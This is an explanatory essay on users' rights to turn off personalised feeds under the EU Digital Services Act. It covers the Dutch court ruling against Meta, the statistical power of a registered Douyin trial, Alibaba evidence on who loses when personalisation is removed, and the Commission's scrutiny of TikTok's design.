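A right to switch personalisation off helps only people who can find the setting and whose choice is saved. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram was hard to find and impossible to save permanently. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken the law by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, calls the case an important early example of private enforcement of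 the Digital Services Act.

The court gave Meta two weeks to keep users' choice in place when they reopen the app or move to another section. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, the order covers only users in the Netherlands, and Meta faces a fine of €100,000 for each day it doesn't comply, up to €5 million. Meta appealed, and the Dutch government's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering gave the hearing date as 26 January 2026.

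Few randomised trials address who would use such a switch. One trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) planned to assign 1,200 users of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, to a control group or one of two treatments. The main outcome is whether they turn off personalised recommendations. The registration contains no results, so it is not evidence that any group uses the switch more than another.

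The trial's size also limits what it could show. With 400 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × 0.5 × √(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.099,

or 9.9 percentage points. If half the participants are women, the interaction estimate has twice the standard error. A treatment would then have to raise use of the switch by about 20 points more in one sex than in the other for the trial to detect the difference reliably. The assumed standard deviation is the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome, so the trial would be more precise if few people switched off. With 5% in each arm doing so, it could detect an effect of about 4 points and a difference between the sexes of about 9, still more than the entire share of people using the switch.

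The evidence about what people lose is better. When Alibaba removed personal data from its home page, women, newer customers and people from smaller places lost the most. Those customers had no choice, though. People who switch personalisation off themselves presumably value privacy more or expect to lose less, so their losses may be smaller. The Alibaba results are a better guide to what would happen if a law made the version without personal data the default and most people kept it.

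The effect of turning off recommendations also depends on what replaces them. In a chronological feed of friends' posts, people with few contacts would soon run out of posts, as they did on WeChat. A list of popular items avoids that problem, but on a service with mostly young users, an older person who turns off recommendations may get a list of items popular with young people.

The Commission seems to doubt that optional controls are enough. In *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the law firm Schjødt interprets the February findings to mean that the Commission wants TikTok to redesign its core features instead. A redesign would reach people who never open the settings menu. It would also affect users who are happy with the current feed, so it becomes more important to measure the effect on each group before and after the change.
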